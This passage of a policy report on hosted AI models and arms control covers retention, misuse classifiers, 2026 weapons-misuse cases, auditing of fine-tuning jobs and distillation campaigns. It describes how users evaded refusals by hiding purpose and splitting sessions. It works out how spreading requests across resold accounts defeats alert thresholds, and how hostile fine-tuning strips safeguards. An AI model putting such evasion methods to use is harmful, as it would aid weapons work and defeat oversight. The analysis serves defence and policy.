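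The terms also change. When Ansari collected Google's documentation in May 2026, the retention period for other developers' most advanced models was 60 days, and it is now 30. A hosting commitment would have to set a minimum retention period, since otherwise a host could delete its logs after a day and still comply.

### Zero data retention and its replacements

Under zero data retention, the host processes a request without storing the prompt or the response afterwards. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it because regulations or duties of confidentiality limit who may hold their records. The host can still screen each request with a classifier as it passes, and Anthropic keeps the results. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, when a customer uses OpenAI's flagship models through Google's cloud on these terms, Google still records token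 counts and response times and may hold text in temporary memory for up to 24 hours.

An auditor who arrived a month later might learn that an account had made 40,000 requests and that the classifier had flagged six. The auditor could not read those six to see whether the classifier was right, or sample the rest to see what it had missed. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. That is reasonable for a hospital, but an arms inspector might suspect a platform like the one that served the chikungunya researchers, and this arrangement leaves the platform to check its own users.

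In 2026, Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer with zero data retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each attempt may look like an isolated oddity, and someone would have to see them together to recognise the method. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to recognise from a single request. From 9 June, the company therefore required 30 days' retention for Fable and Mythos, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements for its other models.

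Anthropic relaxed the retention rule after less than three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models, and that firms in regulated industries could not adopt them. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor its frontier models while keeping zero retention. Anthropic followed with its own plan in September and let eligible customers use Fable without retention in the meantime. Willing's headline includes Mythos in the concession, but Anthropic's terms mention only the Fable models. Anthropic's replacement for the rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in late November (Pogorelec 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*; Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting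 AI Misuse*).

OpenAI and Anthropic both now want software to examine a customer's requests together while the text stays under the customer's control, but they send the alerts to different people. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert and can act on it, but cannot read the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything.

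Either version would work well for a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. Anthropic's works much less well if the customer is the offender, because a company designing a prohibited weapon would hold the only copy of the text and receive the warning about its own behaviour. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and a guilty customer would presumably stop.

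### From a flagged request to a banned account

Screening usually begins with a classifier, a model trained to score text for signs of a particular harm. It runs on the request before or while the main model processes it. The host chooses the score at which to refuse or flag a request. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful requests but also interrupts more of the honest customers.

Another classifier can screen the model's answer. This helps when a disguised request has got through, because the dangerous material may be easier to recognise once the model has written it out. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered some form of output filtering. He then considered twelve combinations of an adversary's skill and role, from an ordinary user to a state that runs the model itself, and rated filtering adequate against only two.

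Hosts can also monitor what happens inside the model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as the model runs. Before monitoring, outside testers had found at least one successful attack for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With the probe running, the number of behaviours with at least one successful attack that it failed to flag fell to 16, though a patient attacker might need only one of those.

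The probe was trained on long sessions in which a model carries out a task in many steps, and it was less useful for isolated requests. On a set of 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity, classifiers built from language models outperformed it when the researchers allowed few false alarms. A detector that keeps checking throughout a long session also has many chances to raise a false alarm, and some of the harmless sessions in the study ran to about a million tokens.

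The host may next review the whole account, because a single question about rocket stability means little on its own but more if the same account has also asked about seekers, warheads and firing ranges. If the pattern looks serious, a person investigates. Google's staff may read flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Anthropic gives a small group of approved reviewers access to flagged conversations and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Investigators can then look for other accounts that share a payment method or a network connection.

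The last step is to ban the account, but a banned customer can easily get around this by buying a resold one. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

### Ten harmful requests among ten million

Serious misuse is rare, and this makes even a good classifier hard to use. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are seriously harmful. Its classifier detects 99% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones:

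- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Chance that an alert is true: 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand

At five minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take more than 830 hours, or a full eight-hour day for over 100 people. Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people look at the classifier's accuracy and forget how rare its target is.

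The result depends heavily on that rarity. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses an estimate that about 8% of requests to language models are malicious in some way. At that rate the same classifier would raise about 792,000 true alerts and 9,200 false ones, so nearly 99% of its alerts would be correct. But the true alerts would include a great deal besides weapons work, and a treaty inspector would be interested in only a tiny fraction of them.

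The host can do much better by counting alerts per account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 50,000 accounts that each make 200, and that one account sends all 10 harmful ones. The host reviews an account only if it sets off five or more alerts in its 200 requests. Assume that false alarms are independent, so that one false alarm on an account does not change the chance of another. The number of false alarms on an innocent account then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. The chance of exactly *k* false alarms is C(200, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests from 200. Adding these chances for *k* from 5 to 200 gives about 2.2 in a million.

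Across 50,000 accounts, the host would wrongly flag an innocent one about once every nine days. The guilty account would set off about 10 alerts and almost certainly cross the threshold. Instead of 10,000 alerts, reviewers would have roughly one account a day to examine, usually the guilty one.

In practice, false alarms are not independent, because people tend to ask about the same things repeatedly. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 accounts belong to security testers whose legitimate requests set off the classifier one time in 20. Each would average 10 alerts, and the rule would flag about 49 of them every day alongside the one guilty account. Missed detections also cluster, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier will probably use it for all 10 requests.

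The rule also fails if the offender spreads the requests across several accounts, which can be done cheaply with pools of resold accounts. If each of 10 accounts sends one harmful request, an account would need four false alarms as well as the true alert to reach five. The chance that the host flags any of the 10 is about one in 1,900. Splitting the requests four, three and three across just three accounts would reduce the chance of a flag to about 20%.

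Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. If two alerts were enough to flag an account, the host would catch about two of the 10 accounts on an average day and flag about 870 innocent ones. A more promising method is to link accounts that, for example, use the same proxy or continue one another's work, and count their alerts together. The host would have to keep records long enough to compare them. Such links could be harder to find if the monitoring data is scattered across many customers' cloud storage.

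### The weapons cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains the most detailed public account of what a host can see when customers work on conventional weapons. Four of its cases involved software or designs for the weapons themselves. The users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and used Claude to speed up their work or do the work of programmers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in the interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving drone or missile software.

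**Air-defence suppression.** A user in China built 12 versions of a set of about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing an opponent's air defences. The software calculated what the opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them. It then ranked the targets and assigned jamming flights over a campaign of several days. The logs also recorded that, partway through, the user changed the scenario's default to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases.

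Anthropic concluded that the user was a defence researcher linked to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. It based this on account metadata and conversations that its safeguards had flagged. It does not report refusing any requests, only banning the accounts after an investigation. By then the user had a working suite, although Anthropic gives no evidence that the Chinese military adopted it. The user had also connected the suite to a model running on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it or cut it off.

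**The anti-torpedo proposal.** Another user in China claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. According to the logs, the user drafted a Chinese-language specification for an anti-torpedo weapon's fire control system, which aims the weapon and times its response. The logs also contained a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and comparisons with US Navy systems, compiled from public sources. After each draft of the proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and revised the text to meet the criticism.

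Anthropic thinks the user was connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy, but could not identify the organisation. Most of the work was paperwork, though the user also wrote parts of the control software and a plan for testing it. Technical certification and operational tests were to follow if the specification was approved, but Anthropic does not say whether it was. Anthropic again describes a ban but no blocked requests. It might well be hard for a classifier to detect this kind of work, since much of the help was editing a long document.

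A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

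This is the only one of the four cases in which Anthropic says its safeguards refused requests, and they blocked many but not all of them. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. The group got as far as firing a guided rocket. Anthropic learned that the test had apparently failed when the group came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that a weapon had entered service. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

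A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision. It used Claude Code to write and test software for coordinating the swarm, steering a drone to its target and locating enemy drone operators. The logs left little doubt about the purpose. The team had trained a vision system on combat footage from Ukraine, with "person" as one of the target categories, and had repeatedly used the same strike point in Donetsk Oblast in its demonstrations.

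The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight or attack. Anthropic could not verify the members' claim that Russian state bodies funded them, and judged that they were not a state entity. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened one of those would have found nothing about weapons. Anthropic doesn't report any refusals in this case either. It banned the accounts, which the team had accessed through rented servers outside Russia.

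Anthropic says its bans "shut down the whole operation" in each case. The bans may have ended the use of the Claude accounts it found, but everyone involved kept the files they had already produced, and at least two of the groups had tools that worked without Claude. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers meant to catch work on weapons and powerful explosives, so the four projects show what got through before then but are a poor guide to how much the new classifiers would block.

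They also don't show how much the help mattered. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this, in which models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle several hundred metres away. The models could revise their code after each of 12 launches. Software by Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80% of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47%. Across all nine settings, it hit the target on 20% of 540 launches, and it almost never hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. A simulation also leaves out much of what goes wrong in the field. The results suggest that a model can be a useful assistant for engineers who can run their own tests, which is roughly how the group in Yemen used one.

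### Telling weapons work from civilian engineering

Much of the work in these cases has a civilian counterpart. Film crews want drones that can follow a moving car, hobbyists install open-source autopilots on cheap flight computers, and engineers who plan air traffic radar calculate its coverage. The code alone would give a classifier as little evidence of the user's purpose as Wybitul's question about viral proteins gives a filter.

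Details around the code, such as a list of targets in Taiwan or a missile's intended range, usually revealed what the projects were for. A host is more likely to find such details if it can review a project over weeks, and this is the best argument for keeping logs. Logs can help in the same way when a customer is buying parts. In a fifth case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request quotes and fill in tender documents, and Anthropic admits that each request looked mundane. But the manager had also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

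Most people with something to hide don't need to be so frank. An engineer could call every target a "waypoint", leave out any mention of the warhead and use another model for the incriminating parts. The cases that Anthropic caught probably overrepresent people who explained themselves, because they are the easiest to recognise. But an honest customer, such as a university rocketry club or a search-and-rescue drone company, could ask a whole series of questions that resemble weapons work, and its account would look more suspicious the longer a reviewer read.

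An account-level review can distinguish many weapons projects from civilian ones, but mainly when the customer leaves evidence of the project's purpose. It cannot show whether a weapon is permitted, because a host's authorised military customers may ask for the same software.

As with the allegations against Moonshot and DeepSeek, the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which has not published the underlying conversations. The company says the cases are notable examples rather than typical misuse, so they do not show how common such work is. Outsiders also cannot calculate the detection rate without knowing how many projects Anthropic missed. In its account of the drone tests, Anthropic also argues that misuse of this kind shows the need for safety measures on the host's platform, and it sells access to such a platform.

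Some of the report seems to go against Anthropic's own interest, which makes it more believable. Anthropic admits that the Yemeni group got past its safeguards and that it could not identify the user behind the anti-torpedo proposal. It also says it shared information on the Yemeni group with public and private partners, who may be able to check it against what they know. Anthropic can point to a separate Microsoft account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in a Russian espionage operation that the report also covers, but it cites no comparable outside account of the four weapons projects.

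Anthropic notes that before AI companies had such logs, governments and United Nations panels usually uncovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public records. A host may notice a project much earlier, while the designers are still writing software. But a second laboratory can examine a recovered missile part, while outsiders can examine a log only if the host has kept it and agrees to share it.

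## Fine-tuning a model behind the interface

A log can show which model answered a request, but some customers use a version they helped to train. They get it through a fine-tuning endpoint, a hosted service that trains a model further on a customer's data without handing over the weights. The host keeps the new version on its servers and can switch it off. But the new version may lose the original model's safeguards during the extra training, so the hosting commitment also covers changes to the model.

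### How a host tunes a model for a customer

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples of the answers it wants. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes customers preparing pairs of prompts and ideal answers, which the service used to make a private version of one of Anthropic's smaller models. The surveying company might upload 5,000 aerial photographs, each with the correct number of vehicles. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) over all *n* tokens. The sum is small when the model is likely to write that answer.

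In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a reward function that scores answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the model tries many answers to each prompt and the service makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks where the customer can recognise a good answer more easily than write one. It also changes what a host has to screen, because there are no sample answers to read and the customer's intentions may be clearest in the reward function.

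The host need not store a full copy of the model for every customer. Google, for example, trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists a common kind, low-rank adaptation, as an option. A table of weights *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has, say, 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. Together *B* and *A* hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*.

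An auditor who checked only that the declared original model was running would therefore miss the customer's changes. Google also lets customers tune an already tuned model further, so the auditor would need records of every round of tuning. Customers can encrypt their tuning jobs and tuned models with keys they manage themselves, and could prevent the auditor from reading these records by withdrawing a key.

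The US Army analysts trained a small open model on Army documents. Hosted tuning could give armed forces much of what those analysts wanted, and with a stronger model, at least for unclassified work. The host may also learn more about a customer's purpose from the training file than from a single request. For example, it could tell photographs of lorries in a quarry from photographs of tanks under camouflage nets. But a customer could hide its purpose by using the lorry photographs to train the model to find vehicles, then using the tuned model to find tanks.

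In published studies, researchers have weakened models' refusals through hosted fine-tuning services, and checking the training examples one by one does not reliably catch this, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini explain in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). Customers can also weaken refusals by accident, because ordinary training data sometimes has this effect. A host that finds weakened safeguards therefore can't conclude that the customer meant harm.

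### Screening, safer training and repair

The easiest defence is to screen the training file with the kind of classifier that hosts use on requests. This should catch a customer who openly uploads weapons instructions. It caught none of the eight hostile training files that Egler and her co-authors assembled, but they had chosen the files partly because screening missed them, so the result doesn't show how often screening fails in practice.

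Some researchers assume that screening will fail and try to make training safer. *Antibody* (2026) considers a host that receives a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. The host has its own set of harmful requests, some paired with refusals and some with harmful answers. It uses a training method designed to reduce the influence of the customer's harmful examples without hurting performance on the customer's task. *Surgery* (2026) also assumes that the host cannot separate harmful examples from harmless ones. It adds that the host is fully responsible for the result because the tuned model runs on the host's servers.

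*Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes using a single safety example to repair the model after training. It criticizes an earlier method, which mixed safety examples into the customer's data, for requiring a large, carefully prepared collection and a lot of computing.

A host can apply such methods to every fine-tuning job without accusing anyone, which makes them commercially convenient. If the method works, the host has a safer model but may never learn that a customer tried to undermine it. That makes these methods less informative for arms control, because an inspector would also want to know who had tried.

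The host can test the tuned model before the customer can use it. For example, the host might ask a few hundred harmful questions and count how many the model answers. But a standard test can miss a change that appears only under particular conditions, and the host may not know which conditions to try.

### Agents that audit a tuning job

Egler and her co-authors built an AI agent with Claude Sonnet 4 to look for those conditions, and gave it access to the training file, the original model and the tuned version. The agent could read individual examples or have other models summarise the whole file, then put the same questions to the original and tuned models and compare their answers. It could also run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, adapt that test to what it had found in the file, and write short programs. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained why.

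The agent can use the original model as a baseline. The customer's training is probably the cause if only the tuned version answers a dangerous question, but probably not if both versions do.

The researchers tried the agent on eight hostile and five harmless versions of OpenAI models, all made through OpenAI's own service. For each set of tools, the agent audited every version 20 times, which gave 160 audits of hostile versions and 100 of harmless ones. As in request screening, the detection rate depends on the threshold that the host chooses:

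| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits reviewed by another agent, using file and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

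In the main result, the agent had all the tools and achieved a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, catching each of the eight hostile versions at least some of the time. The last row may be more useful to a host that must avoid accusing innocent customers. In that test, a reviewing agent read the reports of ten separate audits, could investigate further, and caught almost half of the hostile versions without a false alarm.

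A 1% false-alarm rate is more manageable here than in request screening because hosts handle far fewer tuning jobs than requests. Suppose a host receives 1,000 jobs a month, five of them hostile. At the headline rates, the agent would flag about 2.8 of the hostile jobs (5 × 0.562) and about 10 of the harmless ones (995 × 0.01). A person could investigate those 13 alerts in a month, and more than one in five would be genuine.

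About two hostile jobs would still get through, and a customer the host has rejected can try again from another account. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. Real attempts would not be independent, since the agent detected some kinds of attack much less often than others. A customer who had found one of these kinds might succeed the first time.

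The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a 1% rate in 100 audits of harmless versions amounts to a single false alarm, and those audits covered only five models. Some of the harmless versions' high scores were also partly deserved. One version, trained on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not much help. Its high score is a mistake by the agent if the host wants to catch bad intentions, but not if the host wants to catch weakened safeguards. A treaty would have to specify which, because a government accused of hosting a dangerous version could reply that its customer had only been teaching the model a language.

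All the models in the experiment, including the auditor, are now old. A newer agent might do better, and the researchers expected that access to a model's internals would help. They also warned that a customer could design a training file to confuse or manipulate the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they thought a more skilled attacker might succeed. The experiment covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it did not test how well such an agent would judge a customer's reward function.

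### Looking inside the tuned model

The agent in that study judged models by their answers. Two papers from 2026 look for evidence inside the model, which a host can examine because it holds the weights.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares the change that training made to a model's weights with a bank of reference changes. The paper reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful version scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. When the harmful objective made up 5% of the training, the average AUROC across four models was 0.995, and at 10% it was 1.000. The paper also tested the method on harmful data from collections not used to build the references.

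Those figures are far higher than the 0.811 that Egler and her colleagues reported for their agent with all its tools, but the results can't be compared directly. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Egler's team deliberately collected attacks that evade existing checks. A host also can't work out from an AUROC alone how many attacks it would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even so, the result is encouraging, and a host could run both checks on the same job.

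*CANARY* (2026) examines a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. It argues that when only 1% to 5% of the training data is harmful, the effect may not appear in ordinary answers but has already left a pattern in these numbers. The method doesn't need examples labelled as harmful or harmless, which would help a host facing an attack that nobody has catalogued.

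A foreign inspector could not easily repeat either check. Hosting is meant to prevent outsiders from reading the whole model's weights or hidden states, so the inspector might have to accept the host's word for the result. Adapters might help a little, because they keep the customer's change in a small separate file that is of little use without the original model. An inspector could perhaps examine that file without seeing the rest of the weights.

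### Controls that survive tuning

When a model is trained to refuse a request, the refusal depends on its weights, so more training can remove it. A classifier on a separate server doesn't change when the customer tunes the model. In his survey of controls on deployed models, Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside the model, while controls on the host's platform, such as separate classifiers, limits on use and the power to suspend an account, can persist.

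A host that tunes a model for a customer can still screen what the customer asks and what the model answers, even if it missed a problem in the training file. This is a large advantage over tuning a downloaded copy. Detectors that read the model's internal activity are less certain to work after tuning, because tuning may change the activity they were trained to recognise. A host that relies on one should retest it on every tuned version.

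Companies often tune a model to serve their own customers, which makes it harder to tell who is misusing it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy introduced in November 2026, which lets a business attach a user code to each Gemini request. The codes are like those suggested earlier for resellers' customers, but optional. They let Google attribute a violation to one person and avoid penalising the whole business. But a business that wanted to hide a user could leave the code out or give several people the same one.

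External controls also depend on the host wanting to use them. A host acting on its government's orders could turn off the classifier for the defence ministry alone. Ansari rates none of his twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Who can tune the strongest models in late 2026

Hosts can also limit which customers may tune models and which models those customers may tune. By late 2026, no new customer can simply sign up to tune the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

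OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning programme in stages. On 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company barred organisations that had never tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new tuned versions until 6 January 2027. Existing versions will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. In October, it was due to remove several of the oldest, including tuned versions of GPT-4.

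OpenAI's notice doesn't give a reason for the closure. Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing code written by AI, attributes it to stronger models that need less tuning, and notes that OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. This commercial explanation is plausible, so the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI thought fine-tuning was too dangerous to sell.

Customers can still tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft. Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview in May 2026, but customers need approval to use it (Microsoft, 2026). GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI planned to withdraw the original version from its own API on 11 December. In February, Microsoft had also extended tuning of the older GPT-4o models for existing customers, in an announcement that mentioned hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens (davevoutila,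 2026). So when OpenAI closes its own service, customers may still be able to tune its models elsewhere, and a treaty would have to bind every company that hosts a model.

Google has kept expanding its tuning service, but for smaller models. According to its release notes, supervised tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement tuning is available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through a test version of the API. Google charges 1.5 times the normal price for answers from tuned versions of its newer models. It released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but the notes list no customer tuning for any of them.

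For cybersecurity, Google makes the specialised versions itself. It offers "cyber-permissive" variants of three Gemini 4 models for defensive work, only to customers approved under its Fairwind Program. Google chooses the changes and can test each variant once for all its users. But the variants are deliberately more permissive, so a lot depends on whether Google approves the right customers.

Anthropic is the most restrictive of the three. It tells customers that its API does not currently offer fine-tuning, but that they can ask their contact at the company if they are interested. Customers used to be able to tune Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability and described AWS's platform as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle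 (Legacy)*, AWS began retiring the model in March 2026, which ended new tuning jobs in the affected regions, and removed it from most of its main regions on 10 September.

### Closing the service or keeping it

Closing the fine-tuning service would simplify the hosting commitment. The host would serve one version of each model, the one whose safeguards it had tested, and an auditor would not have to examine thousands of private variants. Customers with ordinary needs might not lose much if Tessl is right that stronger models need less tuning. The best published auditing agent missed more than 40% of hostile versions at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a host could reasonably decide that offering fine-tuning for its most capable models was not worth the risk.

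A customer refused hosted tuning can, however, download an open-weight model and tune that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights addresses only one way of removing safeguards, because customers can also remove them through hosted tuning. Restricting hosted tuning likewise leaves open-weight models available, which is the main argument for keeping the service. When a customer tunes through a host, the host has an account, a training file, a tuned model it can test, and a record of how the customer uses that model. It has none of these when the customer works on its own computers.

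The alternative is easy to find on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined tuned versions of small open models from the site, including some that people had trained for cybersecurity and some whose refusals they had removed. The researchers chose popular base models and a varied set of tuned versions, so their sample doesn't show how common such models are. All had one to two billion parameters, which makes them much weaker than a leading hosted model. The House committees' estimate of a few thousand dollars to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model is more relevant to a military customer.

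How much a refused customer loses depends on how far open models trail hosted ones, which is the subject of the next section. If the gap is narrow, a refused weapons designer can get nearly the same tool by tuning an open model, and the host learns nothing about the project. Some refused customers might turn to a cloud company that tunes open models, as Google Cloud does with Llama 3.1, and that company could still observe their work, but people with something to hide have little reason to do that.

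It is probably best to let any customer fine-tune weaker models but only approved customers fine-tune the strongest. Tuning a hosted model that is no better than open-weight models adds little danger, and the host learns something about what people are doing. The strongest models could have few enough approved customers for a host to audit each job several times and have a person read the results.

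Private arrangements would be harder for a treaty to deal with. OpenAI's notice closes the self-service programme, and Anthropic leaves room for individual requests. Neither company says it would refuse to tune a model for a government. A defence ministry is the sort of customer that might get an unlisted version, so closing the public service would do little to reassure a rival state. The clause on changes would have to cover every tuned version, including private ones, and require hosts to keep the training file and test results for auditors. A ministry that had trained a model on secret documents would be unlikely to agree to that.

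## Copying a hosted model through its answers, and rivals with open weights

A customer who cannot download or tune a model can still save its answers. With enough of those answers, a competitor can train a second model to behave much like the first, and may then publish the second model's weights. The host would still be keeping its promise about weights, because none of its own files would have left a declared server.

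### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In the simplest case, the copier sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and uses them as examples in supervised fine-tuning.

A company that holds the teacher's weights can do this more efficiently. At each point in an answer, it can read the probability *p*ᵥ that the teacher gives to every possible next token *v*, and train the student's probabilities *q*ᵥ to reduce −Σ *p*ᵥ log *q*ᵥ. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the token the teacher produced, but over many answers the average of −log *q* for those tokens approaches the same sum. This is one reason copiers want so many exchanges. Hosting therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

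Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model trained on that reasoning can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The copier can also use the hosted model to grade the student's own attempts, then use those grades as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Copying a model through its answers can cost very little. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, researchers at Berkeley said in early 2025 that they had recreated an OpenAI reasoning model for $450, and a group from Stanford and the University of Washington built its own version for under $50. Both groups started from a capable model that someone else had trained, so these prices cover adding a skill but not training the original model.

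### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
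| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timings that fitted the company's public product plans |

Metadata is the information sent with a request other than its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. Shared payment methods and synchronized traffic also helped identify DeepSeek's accounts.

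Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Individual prompts looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which looked suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

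The next case involved Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges, made through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with the company. In September, Anthropic raised the figure to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added.

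The later accounts were also used far more heavily. The accounts in the letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, while on the busiest day described in the September report, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million, or around 850 each. According to Anthropic, Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, and used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. In the same report, Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges over those three months to Moonshot, and smaller campaigns to Zhipu and Xiaomi.

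Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in June. Global Times quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic later accused as well. He called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was a widely used way to compress models. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, but Tian's reply does not address the false identities.

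Anthropic has a political interest in the matter as well as a commercial one. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it used the February disclosure to argue for them. Its case is strongest where it can be compared with public information, such as MiniMax's product plans, but outsiders would need the traffic records to make that comparison.

### How much the copies gained

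The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much skill one model gained from another, because many of them were not training examples. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up reasoning Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer its customers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. A few well-chosen exchanges might transfer more skill than millions of these.

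Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also says a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about either. That would make blocking dangerous questions a less effective safeguard for hosts, but the company gives no figures for the effect.

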